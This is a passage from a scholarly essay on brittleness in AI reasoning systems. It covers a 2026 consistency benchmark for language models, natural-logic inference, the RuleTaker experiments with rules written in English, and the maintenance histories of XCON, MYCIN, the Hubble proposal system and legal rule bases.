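Language models also challenge the Dreyfuses' and Collins's view that common sense comes from practical dealings with things and people, because the models picked up a great deal of it from text. This weakens the Dreyfuses' belief that a learner must be involved in real situations more than it weakens their case against writing skill down as instructions.

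In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested whether such models are still brittle. They assembled 136 easy questions and three close variants of each, 544 in all. More than half come with an image. One image shows coffee mugs, and the task is to count those without steam. The team kept only questions that some model had failed in a few tries and that at least three out of four people had solved. Eighteen models, nearly all newer than the questions, then answered each question six times.

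The main score is the probability that a model gets a whole family of four questions right on four tries each, or sixteen answers in a row. If c of the six answers to one question are correct, the chance that four of them picked at random are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n. The family's score is the product of the four chances. One wrong answer in six gives 5/15, so a single slip on one question cuts the score for the family from 1 to a third.

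| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all sixteen tries | All sixteen, mathematics and procedures | All sixteen, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 46.5% | 4.1% |

The top five models averaged 85.8% on the sixteen-try score. People got 90.8% of the original questions right on a single try, fewer than the best models did. Nobody tested people sixteen times, and they might well be less consistent than the models. The questions also overstate how often models fail in everyday use, because the team chose ones that had caused failures.

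In about 8% of wrong answers, a model either solved the well-known version of a puzzle when the question had changed a key detail, or accepted a false premise. This is the same problem as with the first houseplant rule, where a good answer is used in a case it no longer fits. When they failed, OpenAI's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives only 7% of the time, Google's 14% and Anthropic's 39%. The team did not check how often models hedge when they are right, so hedging may not be a useful sign that an answer is wrong.

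But an expert system typically fails at the edge of what its rules cover, and an engineer can trace the failure to a particular rule or a missing one. The language models' failures are scattered among questions they can otherwise answer. Among the twelve strongest models, most families with any failure had it on only one of the four questions. On average, about half the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time, and half from questions it got right on only some tries. An engineer may be unable to reproduce the second kind of failure, and has no rule to correct.

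About three quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading an image. People found the visual questions easiest and did worst on mathematics and language, whereas the models did best on mathematics and worst on images. More step-by-step reasoning raised Gemini 4 Carbon's sixteen-try score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematics and procedures, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. This fits the Dreyfuses' view that perception is not step-by-step reasoning. Their worry that different networks would generalise in arbitrary ways looks much weaker now, because models from three companies mostly gave the same correct answers to new questions. The models also tended to fail the same questions. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant.

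Web Directions' *Richard Sutton*, a summary of an interview with him, reports that Sutton considers language models a dead end because they do not keep learning from experience. That verdict is hard to reconcile with what they have helped to achieve since, including the formally verified progress that Kelly and colleagues mention on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids flow. His point about learning is still relevant to brittleness. One of Holland's rules loses strength whenever it leads to a bad result, but a language model that miscounts the mugs today is likely to miscount them tomorrow, unless somebody retrains it or includes the correction in the text it works from.

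## Clark and others: the formal language is the obstacle

Correcting MYCIN took someone who could write the new rule in the program's own notation and check how it fitted with the others, whereas the text that a language model works from can be corrected by adding one sentence of English. In *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (2020), Clark, Tafjord and Richardson called the need to express knowledge in a formal notation a major obstacle to the research that McCarthy's Advice Taker had started, and they proposed leaving the knowledge in English.

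On this view, most of what an expert system needs, apart from tacit knowledge, already exists in natural language, which people can write and check. It is in textbooks, treatment guidelines and journal articles, and in what experts say when a knowledge engineer interviews them. The laborious step is translating it into logic, which also loses meaning because a formal symbol has only the connections that somebody has entered for it.

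Project Halo spent about $10,000 a page to encode chemistry knowledge in a formal language. That figure also includes the cost of deciding how to model the chemistry, and nobody recorded the two costs separately. Writing the knowledge in English would probably save some money, but it is hard to say how much.

Another option is to keep the logic and have a program translate the text into it, which researchers call semantic parsing. Clark and his colleagues knew of few systems that could reliably turn several sentences of text into a formal theory. MacCartney and Manning (2007), in *Natural Logic for Textual Inference*, listed some of what such systems fail on, including idioms, statements about what somebody believes, and relations of time and cause. They too preferred to skip the translation and reason directly with the sentences.

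### Five faults of formal knowledge bases

Yang, Du and colleagues (2023) make the broadest version of the argument in *Logical Reasoning over Natural Language as Knowledge Representation*, a survey of systems that store knowledge as sentences and use a language model as the inference engine. A typical system retrieves a few relevant sentences, uses the model to draw one conclusion from them, and adds that conclusion to the sentences available for the next step. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this looks like an expert system, but argue that it can avoid five faults of older ones.

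| Fault of formal knowledge bases | Why sentences and a language model might avoid it |
|---|---|
| Brittleness: the system fails if the knowledge base lacks something the problem requires | The model has knowledge of its own from training and may fill the gap |
| Knowledge-acquisition bottleneck: experts have to encode what they know in a formal notation | Programs can extract rules from the huge amount of text on the web |
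| Inability to handle raw data such as ordinary text | Ordinary text is what the model takes as input |
| Sensitivity to wrongly labelled examples | Errors in the input affect a language model less |
| Failure to recognise that different symbols have similar meanings | The model represents words as lists of numbers, which are close together for words of similar meaning |

The point about similar meanings is the most convincing. If a houseplant owner types "soggy compost" and the rule contains "wet soil", a formal engine finds no match unless somebody has entered the synonym. Builders of expert systems had to foresee such variations or restrict users to a fixed vocabulary. A language model will normally match the two phrases and apply the rule.

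Brittleness is a weaker argument for writing knowledge in sentences. A language model can probably supply the fact that papyrus grows in marshes, which might save the plant in the hallway. But that fact comes from the model's training, and would be just as useful if the five houseplant rules were written in logic. Advice that relies on it also no longer rests only on sentences that a person can look up and correct.

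Extracting rules from the web would certainly be cheaper than interviewing experts. But Yang and colleagues elsewhere describe information extraction as converting text into structured representations, which is the translation they want to avoid. A program could instead keep the extracted rules as sentences. It would still find only what somebody had written down, and the stockbrokers' accounts of how they chose investments suggest that some of this would be wrong.

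The fourth fault, the trouble with labels, hardly applies to expert systems. MYCIN's rules came from interviews and journals, not labelled examples. Yang and colleagues support their list with Musen and van der Lei's 1988 chapter and a review of inductive logic programming, which learns logical rules from examples. The fourth fault presumably comes from the review.

In *Knowledge Engineering for Clinical Consultation Programs*, Musen and van der Lei found both brittleness and the bottleneck in statistical programs that contain no logic, and they did not blame formal notation for either. The survey defines brittleness as missing knowledge, which is closer to Lenat's view. The difference affects the remedy, because an expert who can write in plain English still has to decide what is worth writing. Yang and colleagues suggest that many medical and legal problems could count as "pure logical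 reasoning problems" with very large rule bases, but this leaves out the work that Musen thought hardest.

Clark and others acknowledge two disadvantages of their approach. A step of formal deduction takes very little computation, but each step in the new systems typically requires running a language model, so problems that need very many steps become nearly impossible. Neural reasoners also depend on their training data, and people can devise inputs that fool them. A formal engine applies a rule correctly even in unusual cases, though the rule itself may be wrong for those cases.

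### Earlier attempts to reason in English

The idea of drawing conclusions directly from sentences is much older than language models. MacCartney and Manning trace it to Aristotle's syllogisms, and its modern form to the linguist George Lakoff, who in 1970 proposed a "natural logic" that would cover every valid inference people can make in ordinary language. The logicians Johan van Benthem and Víctor Sánchez Valencia later made it precise.

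Natural logic works by making an expression broader or narrower. Write x ⊑ y if x is at least as narrow as y, as "penguin" is narrower than "bird". The words around an expression then determine which changes preserve truth. If f stands for those surrounding words, there are two main cases:

- f is upward if x ⊑ y guarantees f(x) ⊑ f(y), so that a broader word may replace a narrower one.
- f is downward if x ⊑ y guarantees f(y) ⊑ f(x), so that a narrower word may replace a broader one.

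MacCartney and Manning's example is "Every meal without wine is a terrible crime". The word "every" puts "meal" in a downward position, which means a more specific word can replace it, so the sentence also holds for every dinner without wine. "Wine" comes under both "every" and "without", and two downward words cancel like two minus signs. The more general word "drink" can therefore replace "wine", since a meal without any drink is also a meal without wine. Both inferences work without translating the sentence into logic, and the only facts they need about meals and drinks are that dinner is a meal and wine is a drink.

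Hugo Liu and Push Singh took a looser approach in *Commonsense Reasoning in and over Natural Language* (2004). They took everyday facts that volunteers had typed into a website as English sentences and arranged them in a network called ConceptNet. Its nodes were fragments of English such as "buy food", connected by about twenty kinds of link for relations such as cause and location. Liu and Singh compared this with formal logic and concluded that the flexibility of English suited practical inferences about a text, such as guessing its context or following a chain of likely effects. ConceptNet was only partly in natural language, because its concepts were in English but people had fixed the kinds of link beforehand.

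A shared test for such programs appeared the following year. In PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005), the organisers, Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini, say that one text entails another if a reader with ordinary background knowledge would typically infer the second from the first. In one pair, the text reports a shootout in May 1993 that killed a Mexican cardinal, and the program must judge whether he died in 1993. The answer counts as true, although strictly speaking he might have been wounded in the shootout and died the next year.

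Sixteen groups submitted programs, and the test had 800 pairs, half of them true. Most programs got between 50 and 60% right, and guessing would get 50%. Five used logical theorem provers, but some of the best results came from programs that did little more than compare words. A separate analysis by hand found that perfect use of grammar would settle 37% of the pairs, and grammar plus a thesaurus would settle 49%. The rest evidently needed other knowledge or inference, which a program would not gain by improving its formal notation or dropping it.

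MacCartney and Manning's own program, NatLog, applied natural logic to problems of this kind. It turned the first sentence into the second by a series of small edits, classified each edit as making the sentence broader, narrower or neither, and combined the results. For example, to get from "An Irishman won a Nobel prize" to a claim that he won the prize for literature, it had to insert "for literature". That edit narrows the claim at a point where only broadening is sure to keep it true, so NatLog correctly did not draw the conclusion.

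On real news text from a later round of the contest, NatLog gave a positive answer (that the conclusion followed) in 24% of cases, and 68% of those answers were right. On the previous round's problems, a system that translated sentences into logic was right in 76% of its positive answers, but it gave them in only about 4% of cases. MacCartney and Manning called such systems precise but excessively brittle. The brittleness comes at least partly from the notation, because one phrase that the system cannot translate may be enough to stop it.

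NatLog was only a modest success, however. Inferences about broader and narrower terms turned out to be rare in the news text, and the program improved an existing system's score by only 25 questions out of 800, mainly by being more careful about when to answer yes. It could also mishandle single words. For example, it dropped "former" from "former student" like any other adjective, and so inferred that a former student is a student. When MacCartney and Manning tested it on a set of 346 textbook problems, they left out 151 because those problems had more than one premise and would have required a search. NatLog therefore could not combine a fact with a rule and pass the result to another rule, as even the houseplant adviser does.

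The computer scientist Lenhart Schubert, in *NLog-like Inference and Commonsense Reasoning*, agreed that natural logic lets a program derive many obvious consequences directly from ordinary sentences. He was sympathetic to the method, but thought that the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck, the difficulty of getting the right sentences for a program to reason with, still stood in the way of broad understanding and common sense.

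### RuleTaker: training on made-up rules

Clark and colleagues tested whether a neural network could chain rules written in English. They used RoBERTa, a 2019 language model with about 355 million adjustable numbers, tiny by later standards. Like later language models, it is a transformer, a type of neural network. Its developers had trained it on ordinary text. Clark's team trained it further on reading-comprehension questions and then on rules, and called the resulting models RuleTakers.

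Earlier tests had mostly required a network to work out a rule from examples or apply a single stated rule. Here each question came with its own set of facts and rules, which the team called a theory, and the answer usually depended on several of them. Nobody could have written enough of these by hand, so the team used a program to generate them.

The program first generated each theory in formal logic, picking a few names and attributes at random and combining them into 1 to 16 facts and 1 to 9 rules (an appendix puts the maximum at 8 rules). Half the theories were about people with attributes such as big, rough or green. The other half were about animals that also chase, like or eat one another. Half the theories of each kind included the word "not". Because the combinations were random, a rule might be that big people are rough, so general knowledge about people would not help answer the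 questions.

A formal reasoner then derived every possible conclusion from each theory by forward chaining, under the closed-world assumption. The program discarded theories that contained contradictions or were circular in a way that left some statement without a clear truth value. It also recorded the depth of each conclusion, which is the number of rules in the shortest chain leading to it. Depth 0 means the theory states the fact directly.

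For theories with chains up to depth D, the program produced up to 4(D + 1) questions. At each depth from 0 to D, it used one proved conclusion as a true statement and negated a conclusion to make a false one. Another 2(D + 1) questions used statements that the reasoner could not prove. The program left half of these unchanged, with the answer "false", and inserted "not" into the rest, which made the answer "true". True and false answers were therefore balanced, so guessing would score 50%.

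Simple templates then turned the theories and statements into English, such as "If someone is ... then they are ..." or "All ... people are ...". RoBERTa received a whole theory and one statement as a single text and returned a number, and the team counted any number above zero as "true". They trained the model to match the formal reasoner's answers. Each of the five training sets drew on 100,000 such examples, and no theory appeared in both training and test.

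### Is Bob green?

Clark and colleagues illustrate the task with a theory of ten facts about Alan, Bob, Charlie and Dave. The facts about Bob are that he is big and that he is round. There are four rules, given here in a different order:

1. Big people are rough.
2. All rough people are green.
3. If someone is round and big then they are blue.
4. If someone is young and round then they are kind.

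To decide whether Bob is green, a formal reasoner starts from the fact that he is big. It applies rule 1 to conclude that he is rough, then rule 2 to conclude that he is green. The statement "Bob is green" is true at depth 2, meaning that its proof chains two rules. Rule 3 also makes Bob blue, but he can be both blue and green because the attributes are not mutually exclusive.

The statement that Bob is kind is false under the closed-world assumption because it can't be proved. Rule 4 requires him to be young as well as round, but no fact gives his age and no rule concludes that anyone is young. The same assumption made it false that the rubber plant was a seedling.

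RoBERTa had no such procedure built in. It received the fourteen sentences and the statement about Bob, and had to produce the answer the procedure would have given.

### Results by depth

The team trained five versions, each on chains up to a different depth, and tested them all on the same 20,192 questions, which went up to depth 5. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Test questions | Trained on depth 0 only | Trained to depth 1 | Trained to depth 2 | Trained to depth 3 | Trained to depth 5 |
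|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 53.5 | 63.5 | 83.9 | 98.9 | 99.2 |
| Depth 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Depth 1 | 57.9 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 98.5 | 98.4 |
| Depth 2 | 34.3 | 36.8 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
| Depth 3 | 20.4 | 23.1 | 71.1 | 98.5 | 98.8 |
| Depth 4 | 10.2 | 11.4 | 43.4 | 98.8 | 99.2 |
| Depth 5 | 11.2 | 12.3 | 37.2 | 97.6 | 99.8 |

Some scores are far below 50% because the version trained only on depth 0 learned to call every statement false unless it appeared in the theory. Most of the deeper questions were about conclusions that do follow from the theory, so it got nearly all of them wrong.

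The version trained to depth 2 was almost perfect on chains of the length it was trained on but got only 37.2% right at depth 5. The version trained to depth 3 got 97.6% right at depth 5, although it had never seen a chain longer than three steps. This is good evidence that a network can learn to chain rules in English beyond the examples it has seen. It is much less clear how far the skill extends, because the test stopped at depth 5.

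Clark and colleagues also checked whether the model's answers depended on the right sentences. They took 5,904 true conclusions from theories without "not" and removed the sentences of each theory one at a time. Removing a sentence that every proof needs should change the answer to "false". Among questions the model had originally answered correctly, its answer changed to "false" in 16,654 of 20,549 such cases (81%). Removing an irrelevant sentence left the answer correct more than 99% of the time.

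A theorem prover would have scored 100% on both. The model's 81% means that in nearly one case in five it kept a conclusion after its support had been removed. That is a serious weakness in a system that people are supposed to correct by editing its text, and it was hard to predict from the ordinary test scores.

The same procedure gives a rough explanation of an answer, since the answer presumably depends on any sentence whose removal changes it. For over 70% of the questions, this identified exactly the sentences that a proof requires. MYCIN and Cyc could display the rules they had used, in order, whereas the removal method shows only which sentences mattered and has to run the model again for every sentence in the theory.

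The result did not depend on RoBERTa alone. BERT, an older transformer, scored 95.3% on the deepest test set after training on examples up to depth 3, and a different type of network that had not been pretrained on large amounts of text scored about 80%. When the team replaced every word in the theories with a random one, so that the rules were no longer grammatical, RoBERTa's score on its own depth-3 test fell from 99.3% to 83.3%. RoBERTa's earlier training on English evidently helped it learn to use the rules.

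### Rules that people wrote

Clark and colleagues next tested the model, without further training, on rule bases that people had written. One was a well-known logic puzzle in which a bird can fly unless it is abnormal, and ostriches and wounded birds are abnormal. Arthur is an unwounded bird, so he can fly, while Colin is wounded and cannot. The "unless" condition is the same device as adding "and the plant is not a marsh plant" to a houseplant rule. Every version trained on chains of at least one rule answered all 40 questions correctly, except the depth-5 version, which missed one question in one of the two wordings.

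The team wrote the other rule bases itself. These four versions have 5, 6, 11 and 12 rules and describe an electrical circuit. A typical chain runs from a closed switch to a complete circuit, then to a current, and then to a glowing bulb.

| Rule base | Trained on depth 0 only | Trained to depth 1 | Trained to depth 3 | Trained to depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit, 5 rules | 77.8 | 88.9 | 100 | 96.9 |
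| Circuit, 6 rules | 70.0 | 80.0 | 100 | 98.3 |
| Circuit, 11 rules | 80.8 | 93.9 | 90.5 | 91.8 |
| Circuit, 12 rules | 91.9 | 97.5 | 86.0 | 76.7 |

Deeper training helped on the two small rule bases but hurt on the largest, where the depth-5 version did worse than the one that called everything false unless the theory stated it. Clark and colleagues traced nearly all the failures to questions about the conclusion of a rule whose conditions did not hold, when that conclusion had a different subject from all of the conditions. In the circuit rules, for example, the conditions are about a circuit and a wire, but the conclusion is about a current. The program that generated the training theories almost never produced rules like this.

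This blind spot, as the team called it, was a form of brittleness, though they treated it as a minor anomaly. No rule in the rule base was wrong, but the program that generated the training data had an omission. Adding another sentence about circuits would not fix it. An engineer would have to change the generator and retrain the model.

All the English so far was stiff and regular. To get more natural English, the team paid people online to rephrase the facts and rules. "Charlie is green" might become a remark about Charlie's green teeth, and one writer described Bob in the snow, "crying from being cold". The team used these rephrasings to assemble about 2,000 theories and 40,000 questions.

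The best existing version of the model got 66.6% right on the rephrased theories, with 85.8% when the text stated the answer and only 25.4% at depth 4. A new version, also trained on some of the rephrased theories, got 98.8% right on rephrasings it had not seen, and 90.1% at depth 4. So the model could handle varied wording, but only after substantial training on it.

Even this was quite different from ordinary prose. The writers could change only a rule's wording. An automatic check rejected any rephrasing that left out one of the original attributes or added another, so each sentence still had a single exact translation into logic. The test also had none of the omissions, repetition and references to earlier pages found in a real textbook.

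### What Clark and colleagues did not claim

Clark and others claimed only that the model reproduced the answers of a formal reasoner. They left open whether it was really reasoning, and even what reasoning would mean for a neural network. Later work found ways to make such models fail.

The theories had fewer than 20 facts, and each rule could have at most one variable, such as the "someone" in "if someone is big then they are rough". Many simple rules need more than one. For example, the rule that a person's father's father is their grandfather needs three, one for each person. RoBERTa could also process only 512 tokens, or pieces of words, at a time. Later models accept far longer texts, but in 2020 a rule set the size of MYCIN's 450 would have needed a separate program to choose the relevant rules.

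The method still depended on formal logic to supply the correct answer to every training question, so it worked only for sentences whose meaning somebody could already express in logic. Clark and colleagues recognised that extending it to sentences such as "most birds fly" would need either a richer formal account, which might not exist, or answers collected from people.

Clark and others also wanted reasoning to be rigorous, so that conclusions follow from the text, but soft enough to tolerate loose wording and obvious gaps, and they saw that these goals conflict. A system told only that buildings have roofs should conclude that a house has one. But strictly, having green teeth does not make Charlie green, although he counted as green in the rephrased theories. Strict reasoning can also go wrong under the closed-world assumption, which treats whatever cannot be proved as false. Given only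 "If my car does not have gas then it is not working", RuleTaker concludes that the car is not working, because it cannot prove that the car has gas.

This limits what the experiment can show about brittleness. RuleTaker was trained to give the formal reasoner's answer, even when that answer is foolish. Given the five houseplant rules and the facts about the papyrus, a perfect RuleTaker would advise no water for two weeks, which could kill the plant. Clark and colleagues hoped to add flexibility later that might prevent such mistakes, by combining the stated rules with knowledge from the model's original training. They called this a significant open challenge.

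The experiment gives more support to their view that the formal language is the obstacle, since it showed that a program can use rules in English without first translating them into logic. Clark and colleagues hoped that people would find such rules easier to create and maintain, and that a user could correct a wrong answer by supplying a missing fact. In a small demonstration, they gave the model sentences stating that metals conduct electricity, insulators do not, plastic is an insulator and nails are plastic. The model answered that a nail does not conduct electricity. When they replaced the sentence about plastic with "Plastic is a metal", it answered that a nail does. McCarthy had wanted programs to take advice in this way in 1959. However, the largest rule base that people wrote for the experiment had twelve rules, and nobody had to maintain it.

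## What it took to keep rule bases up to date

A rule base with a dozen rules needs hardly any upkeep, but large ones can need a lot. XCON, the expert system that the Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure computer orders, had 6,200 rules by 1987, and its engineers changed about half of them every year. Figures like these helped give rule-based programs a bad name, though ordinary programs also take a lot of work to keep up to date. In a 1981 survey of American businesses, maintenance took half of all programming and analysis work. The heavy upkeep may have come from writing knowledge as rules, or it may be typical of any large program that people depend on.

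### Configuring computers at Digital

Digital let customers choose the parts of a computer almost freely, so most of the machines it sold were one of a kind. A typical order for its VAX-11/780 had about 90 components from a catalogue of about 420. Somebody had to check that the parts would work together, add whatever the customer had forgotten, and draw diagrams of where everything went in the cabinets. Digital had tried several times to write a conventional program for this and failed.

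John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University took on the problem in December 1978 and wrote R1, which Digital later called XCON. One of its rules is roughly this: if the program is assigning devices, a certain kind of disk drive has no controller yet, and two controllers of the right type are free, then assign the drive to both. R1 worked by forward chaining, and an average order took about a thousand steps.

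*The Formative Years* (McDermott, 1981) describes how the program grew. A prototype with about 250 rules took three person-months to build and could configure simple orders. McDermott guessed that it contained half the knowledge it needed. He then spent five months showing its output to Digital's experts and writing new rules whenever they found a mistake, which brought the total to about 750. To his surprise, handling special situations took twice as many rules as the basic task.

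Digital tested this version on its 50 most recent orders, and six experts checked every diagram. They found 12 mistakes, so at least 38 of the orders (76%) were right. All but two of the mistakes concerned details that the company's human configurers never worked out. Digital put R1 to work in January 1980 and expected it to get at least 90% of orders right before long.

Instead, between May and December the factories sent in problem reports on about 40% of orders. The reports fell fairly evenly into five groups: wrong component descriptions, wrong rules, missing rules, data entry errors, and misunderstandings by the person reporting. Only the first three were faults in R1's knowledge, and together they affected about 24% of orders, no worse than the test had suggested. This disturbed many people at Digital. McDermott's explanation was that R1 had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible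 orders. Much of what Digital called maintenance therefore consisted of engineers repairing R1's brittleness one order at a time.

The rest came from people wanting something new. One of the main reasons for building R1 was to add missing parts to incomplete orders, but in July 1980 a factory manager complained about these additions. About a fifth of orders were incomplete. For these, the factory built what it could from the parts listed and asked the customer about the others, so diagrams that included extra parts were useless for assembly. R1 then had to configure such orders twice, once with the additions and once without. The factory next asked for a way to handle customers with special requirements, and Carnegie Mellon added the ability to plan the layout of a computer room.

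| Date | Rules | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | about 250 | Prototype for simple orders |
| September 1979 | about 750 | Experts' corrections |
| June 1980 | about 500 | Complete rewrite |
| December 1980 | about 850 | 250 rules for new functions, 100 for missing knowledge |
| About 1984 | 2,500 | More computer models and options |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Continued growth |

McDermott was pleased that the new functions had required almost no change to existing rules, and he took this as evidence that rule-based programs are easy to extend. But the drop to 500 rules in 1980 suggests otherwise. After a year of additions, the program contained redundant rules, groups of rules that a single general one could replace, and roundabout ways of doing easy things. Four people spent about four person-months rewriting it in a newer version of its language. They removed about 150 rules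 just by simplifying and generalising, and another 150 that the new design made unnecessary. McDermott concluded that adding knowledge bit by bit tends to produce a tangled program that is hard for people to read, and he expected R1 to need more than one such rewrite.

The number of rules is a poor measure of how much a program knows. McDermott (1980) reports in *R1* that the program had 772 rules, apparently before it was rewritten, and that only 480 of them were about configuring computers. The others held general knowledge that the program needed to use those 480.

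### A dozen rules a day

Digital set up a group of 12 people to take over R1. *R1 And Beyond* (Polit, 1984), written by an AI specialist at the company, reports that most were engineers with no background in AI, and that none knew the language R1 was written in. They needed about a year, and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon, before they could maintain it themselves. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. To avoid the same difficulty with later systems, Digital began giving new maintainers a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

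The investment seems to have paid off. Histories of AI usually report that XCON configured at least 95% of orders correctly by the mid-1980s and saved Digital $25–40 million a year, although these estimates came from the company.

Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) report in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that XCON had 6,200 rules and that about 50% of them changed every year. That is about 3,100 rules a year, or about a dozen every working day. They considered XCON's performance satisfactory, but it was becoming harder to change. Digital had therefore designed a new rule language, RIME, and was rewriting XCON in it. Soloway and his colleagues assessed how much easier the new version should be to maintain. Because Digital was still writing it, they could evaluate the design's potential but not how much work several years of upkeep in RIME would take.

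Much of the change came from Digital's new computers and options, which would have required updates to any program that configured them, whether or not it used rules. The rewrite is better evidence against the rule format, because Digital probably would not have designed a new language if new products had been the only problem. In *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991) call XCON's maintenance a nightmare and attribute much of the difficulty to rules that do not specify their purpose. An engineer could read a rule's conditions and action and still not know its role in the system.

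Their remedy was to give each purpose a name and make rules refer to it. In their example, a rule states that when the driver's door opens, the car should display its status. Separate pieces of code, all filed under "display status", check the tyre pressure and the brake fluid. An engineer adding a new warning knows where to put it and does not have to change the rule about the door. Part of the solution, then, was to organise rule-based programs more like conventional ones, whose programmers had worked this way for years.

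### Shared facts and firing order

The Hubble Space Telescope's ground staff had the same problem on a smaller scale. They used a rule-based program to turn astronomers' observing proposals into the detailed parameters needed for scheduling. Eight months after the program went into operation, its designer handed it over to a colleague who had little prior involvement with it. *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* (Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal, 1987) describes what made the colleague's job difficult.

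In an ordinary program, one piece of code calls another by name, so a programmer can look up what depends on what. Rules instead read and change a shared store of facts, and any rule that matches the facts may act next. A rule can set off others by adding a fact, or stop them from ever applying by deleting one. The order in which rules act isn't fixed until the program runs on a particular case. The Hubble team kept rules with a similar purpose in the same file, which made it easier to write a new rule but not to find out what it would affect later.

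Suppose someone adds a rule to the houseplant adviser that deletes the fact that the soil is wet if the owner repotted the plant today, since fresh soil has replaced the soggy soil. If the new rule acts first, rule 1 no longer applies and the owner isn't told to stop watering. If rule 1 acts first, the program concludes that the roots are short of air, and deleting the fact afterward doesn't undo that conclusion, so the program still advises no water for two weeks. Both rules are sensible, but the advice depends on which one the engine picks first. In OPS5, the language of the Hubble system, maintainers could choose between two built-in strategies for picking rules but could not write their own.

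Lindenmayer and her colleagues proposed drawing a map of these dependencies, but had not yet built the tool to do it. On the map, an arrow runs from one rule to another if an action of the first can affect a condition of the second. With n rules there are at most n² arrows, so the number of arrows divided by n² measures how interdependent the rules are.

R1 would probably have scored well on this measure. McDermott counted how many different rules could act immediately after each of 666 rules in the 1980 version, and the average was three. That is a narrower kind of connection than the Hubble team's, but as a share of the possible links it comes to

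(666 × 3) / 666² = 3 / 666 ≈ 0.45%.

So the direct effects of a change were very limited, but its indirect effects might spread much further. If each rule leads to three others, a change could reach 9 rules at the second step and 729 at the sixth, more than the 666 rules that McDermott counted. In practice many of the paths overlap, and R1's rules were grouped by subtask, so a change would seldom spread that far, but a maintainer still had no easy way of knowing where it would stop.

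### The rule about tetracycline

William Clancey joined the MYCIN project in January 1975 and within a few months wrote an essay on why one of its simplest rules was hard to understand. The rule was that patients under seven should not get the antibiotic tetracycline. Clancey (1993) recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* that he knew what all the words meant but could not see why the rule was correct.

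MYCIN's rule against giving tetracycline to young children exists because the drug binds to growing bones and teeth and can stain the teeth permanently. MYCIN can apply the rule without this information, but a person needs it to change the rule. A physician who knows the reason can see that the age limit is approximate, that a newer drug of the same family may need the same rule, and that stained teeth are better than death if nothing else will cure the infection. Clancey's original report, *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1981), says that experts in general can break a rule in an unusual case because they can reason about its justification.

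Some of MYCIN's knowledge was in the order of its rules' conditions. The program checked a rule's conditions in order and stopped at the first that failed. If a rule mentioned both age and alcoholism, the builders could put age first so that the program would not ask whether a small child was an alcoholic. Nothing in the rule showed that the order mattered, so a maintainer could easily undo this by rearranging the conditions and would find out only when the program asked the question.

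By the late 1970s, Clancey and his colleagues had come to see a knowledge base as something people have to design and maintain as a whole, rather than a set of separate rules that anyone could add or remove. Clancey later built a new version of MYCIN that kept its medical facts apart from its procedure for diagnosis. This made the design clearer, but he noticed that writing down the conditions behind a rule makes the rule harder to apply. "Ask general questions first" is easy to follow. If you replace it with the circumstances in which it is good advice, such as when time is short and the finding in question is rare, the program needs to know how common the finding is and whether time is short. It may then fail to use the advice when it would have helped.

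Undocumented decisions cause trouble in any software, but a missing explanation is easier to overlook in a rule base because each rule reads like a complete piece of advice.

### Pensions and coal

Trevor Bench-Capon and Frans Coenen of the University of Liverpool studied systems that apply laws and regulations, in which a rule is usually based on a passage in a document. In *The maintenance of legal knowledge based systems* (1992), they thought upkeep was the greatest barrier to using such systems. Their example was an old British pension for people who had already reached pensionable age on 5 July 1948. One section of the law set out who was entitled to it, and another defined pensionable age as 65 for men and 60 for women.

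By the early 1990s, an experienced clerk might have put this as a simple rule that allows claims from men aged 108 or more and from women over 103. The rule picks out the right people, but somebody has to change it every July. A rule based on dates of birth would not go out of date. But both versions merge the two sections of the law, so if Parliament changed the definition of pensionable age, nothing in either rule would show that it depended on that definition. Bench-Capon and Coenen wanted engineers to write one rule for each passage in the source and record where it came from. Some critics replied that a useful system also needs an expert's interpretation of vague terms, which does not correspond to any passage. Bench-Capon and Coenen answered that in the offices they had in mind, this guidance was written down too.

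Researchers working with British Coal on a system for handling compensation claims from injured employees listed the changes a knowledge base would have to keep up with in a year.

| Source of change | Changes per year |
|---|---|
| Court judgments involving British Coal | 10–20 |
| Relevant judgments about other employers | 5 |
| New government regulations | up to 20 |
| Technical instructions | 10 |
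| British Coal's own policy decisions | 10–15 |
| Medical opinion, solicitors' habits, working methods and so on | 30 |

That is up to about 100 changes a year, or two a week. Donald Michie had estimated that builders added about two rules a week to a new knowledge base. If each change affected only one rule, and upkeep went no faster than building, a knowledge engineer could spend all their time just keeping this system current.

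The clerks had to learn about the same changes, so the amount of work depended on the law, whatever form the knowledge took. Bench-Capon and Coenen argued that conventional programs are still easier to maintain. A payroll program also depends on tax law, but it contains only rates and thresholds, which change regularly and with plenty of notice. An expert system is supposed to contain some of what a tax lawyer knows, and that can change whenever a court decides a case. On this argument, expert systems needed more upkeep partly because their builders wanted them to contain more knowledge. A payroll program with a tax lawyer's knowledge would presumably be just as hard to maintain, in any programming language.

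### Three urns and a burglar alarm

People often recommended rules because, they said, you could add or remove one without changing the others. Heckerman and Horvitz (2013), in *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems*, written in the 1980s, distinguish two meanings of this claim. One is only that the program still runs after the change, which is true. The other is that the remaining rules are still correct, which they argue is almost never true when rules carry numbers for uncertainty, such as MYCIN's certainty factors.

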